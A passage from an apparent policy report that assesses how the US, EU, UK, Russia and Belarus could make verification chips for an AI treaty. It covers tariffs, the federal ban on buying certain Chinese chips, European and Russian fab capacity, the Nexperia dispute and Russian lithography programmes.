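Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. In April 2025, BIS opened a Section 232 inquiry into chips from all countries. The inquiry covered "legacy chips" as well as leading-edge chips, bare wafers and chipmaking equipment, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*.

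BIS concluded that these imports threaten national security, given how little the United States produces. The Commerce Secretary sent the report to the president on 22 December 2025, the day before the Section 301 finding, according to the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The findings are not public, according to JD Supra's *Presidential Action on Semiconductors and Critical Minerals Under Section 232*, so outsiders can't check how much of the conclusion concerns mature chips.

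The resulting tariff does not cover mature chips. From 15 January 2026, President Trump imposed a 25% duty on a set of imports that White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes as narrow. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) explains that the duty applies only to logic chips within certain ranges of performance and memory bandwidth, and to products that contain them. The chips covered are mostly AI accelerators, which are exempt if they are going to American data centres.

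That could change, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in September 2026 that a broad chip tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States (Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). The January proclamation also allows for tariffs on chipmaking equipment. Because American fabs import all the lithography machines they use for the finest layers, an equipment tariff would make domestic production more expensive unless the exemptions applied.

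In August 2026, President Trump used a separate Section 232 action to put price floors and a 15% tariff on products made from polysilicon, the raw material for wafers. The United States has only two polysilicon factories, one partly Japanese-owned and the other German-owned, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump unveils trade actions to compete with China on solar and chips* (2026).

### The federal purchasing ban

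Congress had acted before any of these inquiries. From 23 December 2027, Section 5949 of the defence authorisation law for 2023 will bar federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from three Chinese companies: SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The ban also covers their subsidiaries, affiliates and successors, as National Law Review's *Decoupling Chinese Chips* explains.

Hua Hong is not on the list, although it was one of the two Chinese foundries that American suppliers used most. The Commerce or Defense Secretary could add it by determining that it has ties to the Chinese government. Those ties would not be hard to show, since Shanghai's government controls Hua Hong.

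In February 2026, the agencies that write federal purchasing rules published a draft rule, the FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026). Before selling electronics to the government, a company would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into the chips' origin and certify the result. It could do this by searching manufacturers' websites and asking its suppliers. If it later found or suspected a banned chip, it would have to report it within 72 hours, although the law allows up to 60 days. No final rule seems to have been published by early December 2026.

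The ban is broader for critical systems. For example, an agency could not buy a control panel for such a system if the panel used another device containing a banned chip. But agencies would not have to remove equipment they already own, and the law does not stop contractors from using banned chips in their own operations.

Some of the 18 organisations that commented on an earlier outline said that companies could not realistically track chips through such complex supply chains. Some wanted purchasing officers to decide case by case when the ban should apply. The FAR Council instead applied it to purchases of every size, arguing that even a cheap device can carry a security risk. But it exempted commercial products with no alternative source until December 2028, and it protected companies from civil liability when they report a banned chip in someone else's product. Companies may still have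 to redesign products to replace the chips, as the law firm Wiley points out in *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products*.

### China's reply and other criticisms

When USTR opened the chip case, China's commerce ministry pointed out that the US government's own survey had put the share of Chinese chips at only 1.3%. This is a fair point about present reliance, although the figure measures chips by value and Chinese foundries specialise in cheap ones. BIS answers that a shortage of cheap chips can still do great damage, as it did to carmakers and medical device makers during the pandemic. USTR's case also concerns the market share that China is seeking.

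On the broader case, China called overcapacity "a false issue" (Stan, 2026, *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU*). USTR published a separate report on each of the 14 economies to support its findings.

American chip companies share some of the government's concerns but worry that its remedies could hurt them. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) urged USTR to work with allies and avoid measures that would accidentally harm American firms. SIA also reported that many companies without their own fabs worried that too little was being invested in mature-node foundries outside China. A tariff on Chinese chips would not by itself create other suppliers. BIS argues that China's expansion is part of the reason suppliers outside China don't invest, and some of the firms it surveyed agreed. The 18 months at a 0% tariff give buyers time to look for alternatives,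 though USTR did not give that as its reason.

The technology industry has mainly objected to the Section 232 tariff. The Computer and Communications Industry Association estimated in June 2026 that ending the exemption for data centres would cost the American economy about $90 billion a year. Chinese analysts interviewed for *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (Ma, 2026) similarly argued that a broader tariff would raise costs and distort investment without moving much of the industry. Lutnick has responded to such concerns by saying that companies manufacturing in the United States could get relief.

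Some economists doubt the idea of excess capacity. Econbrowser's *What the Heck Is “Structural Excess Capacity”?* (2026) notes that USTR treats utilisation of about 80% as healthy for many industries, a benchmark borrowed from research on steel. SMIC's fabs were nearly full in 2026, so they had no excess capacity by that standard. USTR could reply that a subsidised company may fill its fabs by taking orders away from competitors.

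Gundermann (2026), of CSIS, objects on different grounds, arguing in *USTR's Overcapacity Findings* that the proposed tariffs would hurt American efforts to solve the problem worldwide. USTR responded to the general debate by publicising support from American trade and industry groups, according to EconoTimes' *US trade groups back proposed tariffs on excess production* (2026). That support shows who expects to benefit, but it doesn't address whether the tariffs would hurt those efforts.

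### Buying Chinese chips and proving a chip's origin

The survey measured which chips companies buy, which is a poor guide to what the United States could make. American fabs could supply a verification chip regardless of how many Chinese chips are in American cars.

The tracing problem matters more, because a treaty party would need to show that each verification chip came from the right fab. Most companies in the survey could not have done this for their own products. It would be easier for a government, which could order a single design directly from one fab and require complete records.

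Those records would start with a number that the fab marks on each wafer. When the fab tests the wafer, it can write that number and each chip's position on the wafer into the chip's permanent memory. The packaging plant would log the number on arrival, and the final test would read it again. A forger could copy the number onto another chip, so each chip would also need a secret key to authenticate it. Like the Pentagon's embedded tags, the key would not reveal whether a chip was altered before or during production, so laboratories would still have to cut open a sample of chips.

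A monitoring device's other chips would be harder to trace than its verification chip. Suppose a device has 100 of these ordinary chips, all bought through distributors. If 2.8% of such chips come from Chinese-owned foundries, the chance that the device contains at least one is about 94%. Many of the chips from those foundries would only manage power, but some could be memory or network chips, which handle data, and Cankaya's rule would require the United States to distrust those. The designers could reduce the risk by using fewer chips and buying each one directly from a manufacturer that discloses which fab made it.

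The purchasing ban's certificates would be too weak for a treaty. If they work, it is because American courts can punish a supplier that lies. They can't punish a rival government that way, so a state that relied on a third country's chips would want its own inspectors to check the fab's records and test samples.

The ban could also hinder a treaty. In Aarne and Petrie's two-bloc design, every AI chip would have an American and a Chinese processor beside it. If SMIC made the Chinese one, federal agencies could not buy that hardware after December 2027 without a waiver, an exception or a change in the law. The tariffs would be a much smaller obstacle, since even a 50% tariff on a verification chip would probably add less than 50 cents.

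## Assessing Europe and the United Kingdom

Europe could supply the third processor that Cankaya recommends, one that comes from neither the United States nor China. The European Union has working fabs at every node from 28nm to 180nm, the leading lithography company and three of the main designers of secure chips. But its largest foundry has a majority owner in Abu Dhabi, its next large foundry will belong mostly to TSMC, and most European-owned fabs make chips only for their owners. The United Kingdom makes almost no digital logic.

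### The fabs that can make logic

The wafer counts for the first two fabs come from published plans and news reports. The other wafer counts and most of the nodes are rough estimates.

| Fab | Owner | Wafer size | Logic nodes | Wafers a month | Sells capacity to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries, Dresden, Germany | Majority held in Abu Dhabi | 300mm | 22nm, 28nm and some older | 79,000 | yes |
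| ESMC, Dresden (under construction) | TSMC (Taiwan), 70% | 300mm | 12–28nm | 40,000 planned | yes |
| STMicroelectronics, Crolles, France | French and Italian governments are the largest shareholders | 300mm | 28–130nm | 50,000 | rarely |
| STMicroelectronics, Rousset, France | as above | 200mm | 90–180nm | 35,000 | no |
| STMicroelectronics, Agrate, Italy | as above | 300mm | 90nm and older, mostly analogue and power | 10,000 and rising | no |
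| X-FAB, Corbeil-Essonnes, France | X-FAB (Belgium) | 200mm | 110–180nm | 20,000 | yes |
| LFoundry, Avezzano, Italy | Came under Chinese control in 2016 | 200mm | 90–150nm | 40,000 | yes |
| Infineon, Dresden | Infineon (Germany) | 200mm and 300mm | 90nm and older, mostly power | tens of thousands | no |
| Bosch, Dresden | Bosch (Germany) | 300mm | 65nm and older | perhaps 10,000 | some |
| NXP, Nijmegen, Netherlands | NXP (Netherlands) | 200mm | 140nm and older | 30,000 | no |

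GlobalFoundries' Dresden fab makes about 950,000 wafers a year and should reach 1.1 million by the end of 2028, according to Particle.news' *Globalfoundries Launches €1.1 Billion Dresden Expansion to Reach 1.1 Million Wafers*. Tom's Hardware gives a target of 1.5 million, which looks too high because ESMC's owners are spending more than €10 billion on a fab for 480,000 wafers a year. Even at an existing site, €1.1 billion would hardly pay for another 550,000 wafers a year. At its present size, the Dresden fab could make the equivalent of the 19,000-wafer order in a little over three days. Its 22nm process needs silicon-on-insulator wafers from Soitec in France, so the EU produces a material that the United States has to import.

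For an outside customer at 180nm or 130nm, X-FAB's plant near Paris is probably the best choice. It would need about a month for the 19,000 wafers, or a little over two months for Earl Grey at 180nm. X-FAB's German fabs work at 350nm and older nodes. LFoundry also has suitable processes, but a European relying party would be buying from a Chinese-owned company.

STMicroelectronics (ST) is an integrated device manufacturer like Texas Instruments, but it would be easier to use as a foundry. Universities and small companies have ordered 28nm prototypes from ST's fab in Crolles for years through CMP, a French broker of shared manufacturing runs, so a design kit for outsiders already exists. ST's fab in Catania, Sicily, mainly makes power chips.

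Infineon opened a second Dresden fab in July 2026, but built it for power and analogue chips. Evertiq reported in November that Bosch plans to open more of its capacity to outside customers. NXP reportedly intends to close its Nijmegen fab within about ten years, so treaty parties that needed replacement chips in the late 2030s could not count on that fab.

IHP, a publicly funded German research institute in Frankfurt an der Oder, runs a much smaller line that may be as useful as any of these. It makes 130nm chips on 200mm wafers and has published its process design kit. It could not produce 20 million chips in a reasonable time, but Cankaya's "instructor" processors might need only about ten wafers. IHP also has no commercial owner to persuade.

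### ESMC at the end of 2026

ESMC, the European Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, had a finished building shell but no production machines in late 2026. TSMC was to own 70%, and Bosch, Infineon and NXP 10% each, according to fDi Intelligence. ESMC plans to make 40,000 wafers a month, with flat transistors at 28nm and 22nm and fin-shaped ones at 16nm and 12nm, according to Evertiq's *ESMC holds topping-out ceremony at Dresden fab site* (2026).

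Builders completed the main structure of ESMC's German fab in September 2026, and the company's president said the project was on schedule and within budget (Focus Taiwan's *Construction of TSMC fab in Germany on track* (2026)). The first machines should arrive in the second half of 2027, according to the Taiwanese news site SETN's *台積電德國廠封頂儀式* (2026). Saxony's economy ministry expects the fab to open at the end of 2027 (Sächsisches Staatsministerium für Wirtschaft's *Wirtschaftsminister Panter in Taiwan* (2026)). This leaves six months at most to install and test the first machines, so early output will probably be small. The fab should reach full capacity by 2029, according to the European Commission's *Commission approves €5 billion German State aid measure to support ESMC*.

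ESMC will be an open foundry, so any customer can place orders. At full output it could make the 520 wafers for Earl Grey at 28nm in less than half a day, and the 208,000 wafers for the large guarantee processor in a little over five months. The second figure holds only if the whole fab works at 28nm, and the published plans don't give the share that will.

### What the bloc has and what each country has alone

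A treaty could bind the EU as a bloc, its member states separately, or both. Nuclear safeguards offer a precedent for binding both, because the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) and its member states without nuclear weapons signed an agreement together with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The assessment depends on who signs, because no single member state has everything the bloc has for making chips.

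| Country | Logic fabs under national control | Logic fabs under foreign control | Other strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Infineon, Bosch and IHP, 65nm and older | GlobalFoundries, ESMC | Lithography lenses, silicon wafers, masks |
| France | ST at 28–180nm, shared with Italy | X-FAB | Silicon-on-insulator wafers, chip-security laboratories |
| Italy | ST, shared with France, mostly analogue and power | LFoundry | Silicon wafers |
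| Netherlands | NXP, 140nm and older | none | Lithography and deposition machines |

Germany has the most foundry capacity but controls none of it at 28nm. ST's 28nm fab in France is under European control, but the French and Italian governments split a 27.5% stake in the company equally, and neither can direct it alone. In 2025, they disagreed openly about its management. If France signed a treaty and Italy did not, the two governments could want different things from ST.

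The EU avoids most of these gaps. A 28nm chip could be made in Crolles with masks from Dresden, then packaged in Portugal, without leaving the EU. However, the American company Amkor runs the Portuguese plant, so a strict relying party would want its own inspectors there.

### Lithography and secure chips

The EU is stronger in lithography than the Netherlands is alone. According to the writer Marc Hijink, quoted by SEMI, suppliers provide more than 80% of the value of ASML's products, and most of those suppliers are in Europe. The main part of a DUV machine that Europe lacks is the laser, which is made in the United States. A European fab would have ASML's engineers and most spare parts close by, but it would need a stock of laser modules because they wear out.

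Europe's other strength is in the chips inside bank cards, SIM cards and passports. Infineon, NXP and ST are among the world's leading designers of these chips. The chips have to resist a thief who cuts them open or disturbs their power supply, so their designers have already solved many of the problems in designing a verification chip.

Independent laboratories already test secure chips under an international scheme called Common Criteria. They study the design documents, attack sample chips and check how the design and production sites protect secret information. German and French government agencies issue many of the certificates. The same laboratories could examine a verification chip, although they test samples with the manufacturer's help and can't prove that every chip matches the design. Many European secure chips are made in Asian foundries, especially at 40nm and below. Adapting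 one of those designs to a European fab would take about as long as adapting any other design.

### How Nexperia lost its packaging plants

Nexperia, a Dutch company that grew out of Philips' chip division, makes very simple parts such as transistors, diodes and logic chips with a handful of gates. It could not make a verification chip, but its recent history is the best available example of how a domestic fab can depend on a foreign owner and on packaging abroad.

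The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Nexperia kept making wafers in Hamburg and near Manchester, but the head of its Chinese unit said in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026) that about 70% of the company's shipments came from a packaging plant in Dongguan, in southern China.

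In June 2025, American officials warned the Dutch government that Nexperia could lose access to the US market if Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, remained Nexperia's chief executive (Dutch News' *US officials had warned about "problematic" Nexperia in June* (2025)). On 30 September, the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, which no Dutch government had used since 1952. The stated reason was that Zhang had improperly moved assets, money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). The order let the minister block company decisions. In a separate case brought by Nexperia board members, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under a trustee.

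China responded on 4 October by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. The European fabs could still make wafers, but most of the finished chips were stuck in China. Carmakers scrambled for other suppliers of parts that control headlights, airbags and anti-lock brakes (ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* (2026)), and Honda cut production in North America. Later that month, Nexperia's Dutch managers stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plant in Dongguan, leaving it short of them.

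China agreed to let exports resume as part of a trade deal with the United States, and the Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November 2025. Nexperia must still report any transfer of production resources or knowledge between its sites, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff.

Nexperia remained split. In February 2026, the Amsterdam court ordered an investigation and found that the split had severely disrupted production (Just Auto's *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe*). Nexperia has lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries, including important packaging plants, and booked $1.18 billion in one-off losses for 2025 (Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026)). The Chinese side has found its own supply of wafers. Its top executive said it had moved to mass production on 300mm wafers less than 11 months after the cut-off (Zhang's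 *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026), in the state-run *China Daily*).

The dispute was still in the courts in early December 2026. Wingtech has asked a court in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan and the restoration of its control over Nexperia, while Nexperia wants $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three others (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). On 11 November, the Amsterdam court allowed the officials it had appointed to look for new investors. It also ordered Wingtech not to obstruct them, with fines of up to €300 million if it does (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026). Wingtech plans to appeal. Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said the company could still reunite with its China operations (TechNode, *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite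 with China operations*, 2026).

On the independence scale, the Dutch intervention gave the authorities something close to grade 2 for a time. It could not give them grade 3, because the Dutch government could not compel a plant in Dongguan to ship chips. Each side has also been slow to replace the half of the production chain it lacked. The Chinese side needed most of a year to replace wafers for some of the simplest chips, and after more than a year the Dutch side is still adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. A state that wants its own verification chips should arrange domestic packaging before production starts. This would be fairly cheap, since packaging 20 million chips takes only about ten wire-bonding machines.

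### The United Kingdom

Britain has several working fabs, but none that makes ordinary digital logic in volume at the nodes a verification chip needs.

| Site | Owner | Main products |
|---|---|---|
| Newport, Wales | Vishay (United States) | Power chips, on 200mm wafers |
| Greenock, Scotland | Diodes (United States) | Analogue and power chips |
| Stockport, near Manchester | Nexperia | Power transistors |
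| Glenrothes, Scotland | Semefab (United Kingdom) | Sensors and older analogue chips |
| Newton Aycliffe, County Durham | Ministry of Defence | Gallium arsenide chips for military equipment |
| Durham | Pragmatic (United Kingdom) | Simple logic on flexible plastic |

Pragmatic makes digital logic, but its transistors are much larger and slower than silicon ones. A flexible processor it demonstrated with the British chip designer Arm in 2021 had about 18,000 gates and ran at 29 kilohertz. Earl Grey's logic is more than 130 times as large.

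The Newport fab is the most plausible site for a British logic line. Nexperia took it over in 2021, and the following year the British government ordered Nexperia to sell it on national-security grounds. Vishay completed its $177 million purchase of the fab in 2024. The fab can print features of about 180nm and process roughly 30,000 wafers a month, ten times as many as the small fab in the earlier examples. But it would need a logic process, a design kit and engineers who know both. Putting these in place could easily take two or three years, even with a licence from another company.

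*Advice on building a sovereign AI chip design industry in the UK* (2025), from the government's Council for Science and Technology, recommends that British companies design chips and have overseas foundries make them. It puts the cost of a new leading-edge fab at about $20 billion. That cost is a good reason not to compete with TSMC, but it has little bearing on a 180nm line, which would cost far less, as the price of Newport shows. The council was considering how Britain could profit from AI chips and did not address whether the country might one day need to make chips itself.

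The council also wants the government to negotiate national access to foreign foundries' design kits and shared prototype runs. If Britain accepted the less strict standard that Baker and colleagues describe, it could use such an agreement to order verification chips from an ally. Under Cankaya's rule, Britain would have to use the Newport fab or build a new one.

Britain could contribute more through design. LowRISC, the non-profit organisation that maintains OpenTitan, is in Cambridge. Experienced chip designers are scarce, though. The council estimates that, with its plan for 50 new AI chips, Britain would need 12,000 new designers over five years, while universities would supply about 4,500. Adapting an existing open design would take far fewer people than the hundred or so the council allows for each AI chip.

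### What the EU Chips Act has added

The EU Chips Act of 2023 aims to double Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. It lets governments subsidise fabs that are the first of their kind in Europe. The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2025 that the EU was very unlikely to reach the target.

Two subsidised projects add logic capacity at mature nodes. Germany is giving ESMC €5 billion and GlobalFoundries €495 million, or 45% of the cost of GlobalFoundries' Dresden expansion, according to heise online's *Globalfoundries receives 495 million euros for foundry expansion*. ESMC's 40,000 wafers a month and GlobalFoundries' extra 12,500 equal about 118,000 8-inch wafers a month. That is roughly 6% of the EU's capacity for chips of all kinds, and about as much as SMIC alone added in 2025. Not all of ESMC's capacity will be at 28nm.

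The GlobalFoundries project may matter more for a treaty than its size suggests. Production will be entirely within the EU to meet strict security requirements, according to Digital Watch's *EU supports Germany's semiconductor expansion*. A European relying party would want this kind of arrangement, apart from the foundry's ownership.

Most of the other projects will add little capacity for making logic chips. X-FAB's €128 million is for a plant in Erfurt that will make tiny mechanical devices such as sensors, and Infineon's new fab makes power and analogue chips. In July 2026, the European Commission approved another €659 million in aid for four German plants (Reuters' *EU approves €659 million in German aid for four chip plants*). Intel cancelled a large fab planned for Magdeburg, and plans for a large joint ST and GlobalFoundries fab at Crolles, which was to make 620,000 wafers a year,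 have stalled.

As a condition of its subsidy, ESMC must prioritize orders for "crisis-relevant products" if the EU declares a chip shortage, according to the European Commission (2024). GlobalFoundries and X-FAB have accepted similar duties. But a treaty deadline is not a chip shortage, so a government that wanted fab time for verification chips would probably still need a contract. The EU could change this by making treaty verification a reason for priority orders in the planned Chips Act 2.0. That law has not yet added any capacity, and any fab it funded would take several years to build.

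### Independence grades

These grades assume a small order, and no supervised run has confirmed them.

| Party | 28–40nm | 65–90nm | 130–180nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| France | 1, or 3 with Italy's agreement | 1, or 3 with Italy's agreement | 1, or 3 with Italy's agreement |
| Germany | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | none | none | none |

The EU reaches grade 2 at every node through ST. Grade 3 is plausible because ST's Crolles fab would take less than a day to fill an order for Earl Grey at 28nm, and under a week to fill even the 19,000-wafer order. It could therefore finish either order with its normal stocks of Japanese photoresist and American spare parts. The EU falls short of grade 4 despite having ASML, because its fabs also rely on American machines to implant atoms and Japanese machines to apply and develop photoresist.

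France's grades depend on how strictly one reads "control". ST's 28nm process recipes and engineers are at Crolles, and the French government could probably compel production there in an emergency, but Italy would have reason to object.

Germany's grade at 65–90nm is the weakest in the table. It relies on Infineon and Bosch, whose lines mostly make power chips, sensors and car electronics. Either company would need time to prepare a dense logic process for an outside design. IHP has a working process at 130nm, but only for small quantities.

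Britain has no grade because a fab's independence is assessed only if it makes logic chips. If the Newport fab started a 180nm logic line under its present owner, Britain would reach grade 1.

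## Assessing Russia and Belarus

Russia is the best available test of how well old fabs run with little foreign support. Western companies stopped selling tools, parts and chemicals to Russian fabs in 2022, and the fabs are still running. But they make logic in volume only at 180nm and older, and Chinese suppliers have probably replaced many of the Western ones. Belarus has an older fab and a company that helps Russia build lithography machines. Russia's main fab would probably need about a year for the 19,000-wafer order, and packaging the chips could take longer.

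### The four chipmakers

The entries for Angstrem and Integral are rough estimates.

| Company | Regular production | Claimed, or made in small numbers | Wafers a month | Main source of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mikron, Zelenograd | 180nm and older | 65nm and 90nm | 3,000 in 2022; 6,000 planned for 2025 | Western makers, some second-hand |
| NM-Tech, Zelenograd | none confirmed | 130nm and 250nm; 90nm in development | 3,000 or 15,000 planned | AMD, second-hand |
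| Angstrem, Zelenograd | about 600nm and older | none | few, on wafers smaller than 200mm | Soviet and 1990s plant |
| Integral, Minsk | 350nm and older | none | perhaps 1,000 | Soviet, Belarusian and older Western makers |

**Mikron** is the largest chipmaker in Zelenograd, an electronics town on the edge of Moscow. It got its 180nm process from STMicroelectronics (ST). According to Evertiq's *Mikron buys licensce from ST to make EEPROMs*, the plan was to copy ST's fab in Rousset, France, at 1,500 to 2,000 wafers a month. The licence also covered EEPROM, a type of memory that keeps its contents without power, which a verification chip could use to store its keys. When the trade magazine Elektronika visited in 2018, Mikron mainly made identification chips, which are similar to security chips.

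Mikron has a working 90nm process, but it is hard to tell how much the company makes with it. ZeptoBars (2015), a blog that photographs the insides of chips, examined Mikron's first commercial 90nm product, a 16-mebibit memory chip, and found memory cells about as small as expected at that node. The blog also reported that tiny volumes and a shortage of money had held back the transfer of the technology. Mikron says it has also developed a 65nm process, but no 65nm product seems to have sold in quantity.

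The company is short of money. It has borrowed more than 11.6 billion roubles (about $157 million) against its buildings and equipment, mostly to refinance older loans, and lost money in 2025, according to CNews' *Чипмейкер №1 заложил недвижимость и оборудование* (2026).

**NM-Tech** owns what was supposed to be Russia's most modern fab. Its predecessor, Angstrem-T, bought a used production line from AMD and went bankrupt before producing much. The state development bank VEB then bought the plant through a separate company. NM-Tech says it has mastered the 250nm and 130nm processes and plans to reach 15,000 wafers a month in 2028 (Dexter 2026, *В России запустят крупную фабрику мощностью 15 тыс. пластин в месяц*). CNews reported that a draft government programme put the plant's capacity at only 3,000.

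NM-Tech's sales suggest it currently produces very little. Its revenue in 2024 was 649 million roubles, or about $7 million at that year's exchange rate, and it lost 1.2 billion roubles, Zelenograd.ru reports. Even if all the revenue came from wafers at $1,000 each, it would have sold fewer than 600 wafers a month. VEB has also given it a credit line of 116.4 billion roubles, which it must repay by the end of 2027, before the fab is due to reach full capacity. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was preparing to buy the company in the autumn of 2026 at a valuation of about 19 billion roubles.

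If NM-Tech succeeds, it could be more useful for a treaty than Mikron, because it plans to take orders from designers without fabs. Its planned products include a secure microcontroller based on RISC-V, the open instruction set that OpenTitan also uses.

**Angstrem**, a separate company next door, makes older chips, many of them for the military. It owes 238.1 billion roubles (about $3.2 billion) to VEB, according to CNews' *«Ангстрем» могут забрать в мегакорпорацию в 2028 году* (2026). In February 2026, a court approved an 18-month rescue plan in Angstrem's bankruptcy case (The Moscow Times, 2026).

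**Integral**, owned by the Belarusian state, makes simple logic, power and analogue chips. Russian military demand appears to have improved its finances since 2022. Its densest process, 350nm, is too coarse for a design like Earl Grey. If the chip's area scaled with the square of the node, Earl Grey would cover about 190mm² at 350nm, and 20 million of them would take roughly 340,000 wafers.

### Running without Western suppliers

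Sanctions hit Russia's chip designers hardest. TSMC had made the best Russian processors, the Baikal and Elbrus series, but stopped after Russia invaded Ukraine. No Russian fab could make these chips, which needed 28nm or 16nm processes.

The fabs lost their equipment makers' engineers, spare parts and software updates, along with Western and Japanese photoresist and gases. They have coped partly by buying used equipment. Mikron's 2022 plan to double its capacity relied on used tools and 10 billion roubles of state money, according to ICT.Moscow's *Mikron Plans to Increase Production of Silicon Wafers for Chips by 2025* (2022). No published figure seems to confirm that it reached 6,000 wafers a month. Parts have also come through intermediaries in third countries, and Chinese companies now probably supply much of the material that Russia can't make.

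Many of the chipmaking tools at Element, the group that owns Mikron, are very old. CNews' *В главном микроэлектронном холдинге страны 60% оборудования старше 25 лет* (October 2026) cites figures from an Element manager. About 43% of the tools dated from before 1990, another 15% from the 1990s, and only 9% from 2010 or later, while 27% had no recorded date. CNews added that the lack of parts and service was reducing the share of chips that work.

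Element answered that the oldest tools make chips with features of a micrometre or more, on small wafers, and that its 200mm lines have the newest equipment. This is a reasonable point, so the figures are a poor guide to the 180nm line a treaty would use. But newer Western tools are also the most likely to need their makers' parts and software, while an engineer can often repair a machine from 1985 with parts from a local workshop.

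Neither Mikron nor NM-Tech publishes its yield. The best public estimate of output comes from Konstantin Lapotko, a project manager at SNDGLOBAL, whom Dexter cites. Lapotko thinks Russian fabs process about 8,000 wafers (200mm) a month, while Russian demand for chips at 90nm and older would require about 30,000.

Russia has never been completely cut off, so the survival of these fabs does not contradict the earlier estimate that a fab would last perhaps a year after a complete cut-off. The past four years show that a 180nm fab can manage without Western support if it can buy from China, which is less than grade 3 on the independence scale requires.

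### How long the treaty order would take

Mikron doesn't publish its spare capacity, so the calculation has to use a range of estimates for it. The time in months is 19,000 divided by the number of wafers Mikron could set aside each month.

| Mikron's capacity | A tenth set aside | A quarter set aside | Half set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 wafers a month | 63 months | 25 months | 13 months |
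| 6,000 wafers a month | 32 months | 13 months | 6 months |

If the expansion went as planned, Mikron could plausibly set aside a quarter of the fab for the order, which would then take 13 months. At a 50% yield instead of 90%, it would take almost two years. Making Earl Grey at 180nm would take two and a half years. The government could order Mikron to set aside more of the fab, but that would leave fewer chips for bank cards, transport tickets and weapons.

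Packaging looks like a tighter limit. A new line at NIIET, another Element company, was designed to package up to 10 million chips a year but packaged only about 1.5 million in roughly its first year. At that pace, 20 million chips would take more than 13 years. The Zelenograd Nanotechnology Center (ZNTC), which also develops Russia's lithography machines, planned a packaging line for up to 100,000 chips a month (www1.ru (2026)). In 2024, the Russian press reported that more than half of the chips in some batches of Baikal processors packaged in Russia were defective. Russia could add the ten or so wire-bonding machines it needs, but it would probably have to buy them from China.

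Russia could easily produce the ten or so wafers needed for Cankaya's "instructor" processors, and the ZNTC line could package the chips in a few days.

### The domestic lithography programme

Russia is one of very few countries trying to build its own lithography machines for these nodes. ZNTC works with Planar, a company in Minsk that has made chip equipment since Soviet times.

Their 350nm machine is the more advanced project. It prints on wafers up to 200mm across, uses a solid-state laser instead of a mercury lamp, and costs 392 million roubles (about $5.3 million) in its basic version. ZNTC was due to deliver the first production unit in December 2026 to Mapper, a Moscow company that makes tiny mechanical devices and processes no more than 5,000 wafers a year, according to Dexter. The second unit is for an Element company.

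The machine can expose 43 200mm wafers an hour. A line that made 3,000 wafers a month with 20 masks would need 60,000 exposures a month, which three machines could do by running 70% of the time. The three would cost about $16 million. Each takes around 18 months to build, so a government would have to order early.

The 130nm machine is still a prototype. Russia's industry ministry signed a 5.55 billion rouble contract for it in December 2021, with completion due by 31 December 2026. ZNTC finished the third stage more than four months late, and the ministry demanded a 139 million rouble penalty, according to CNews. The work accepted in August included two prototype lasers, masks and a stand for testing lenses. In September, industry minister Anton Alikhanov said acceptance tests of the whole machine would start in the autumn and finish by the end of the year (РИА Новости's *Алиханов рассказал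 о разработке российского литографа на 130 нанометров* (2026)).

ZNTC's chief executive, Anatoly Kovalev, blamed the delay on foreign suppliers after the European Union sanctioned the company, which implies that the project still depends on foreign parts. Kovalev expects to complete the contract on time and plans to deliver production machines from 2027. Shilov (2026), in *Russian firm completes country's first 130nm-capable chipmaking tool*, considers volume production unlikely before 2029. The later date seems more realistic because the 350nm machine took well over a year to go from finished prototype to first delivery date.

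Masks are another gap, and CNews calls them an important vulnerability of Russian electronics. The government may bring a new mask centre into a planned national chip company. In July 2026, ZNTC announced an electron-beam machine that can write masks, with a stated design rule of 150nm (CNews).

### Earlier targets and results

Russian officials have set many targets for finer nodes and missed most of those that have come due.

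| Target | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 90nm production on a larger scale by the end of 2022 | Mikron's output appears small, and NM-Tech is still developing the process |
| A 350nm lithography machine in 2024 | Prototype finished; first production unit due in December 2026 |
| A 130nm lithography machine by the end of 2026 | Prototype in acceptance tests |
| 65nm chips by 2026 | No sign of volume production |
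| 28nm chips by 2027 | The fab that might make them is still a plan |

That fab, Volga, would be in Tatarstan, about 700 kilometres east of Moscow. Element has chosen a site and wants to start with 55nm to 40nm chips, using "technology donors" it has found in China (CNews, *«Элемент» строит современный завод по производству чипов 55-40 нм*, 2026). It would move to 28nm five years later (Dexter, *В России планируют производство 28-нанометровых чипов*, 2026). Even if Volga opened in 2028, Russia would not make 28nm chips before 2033.

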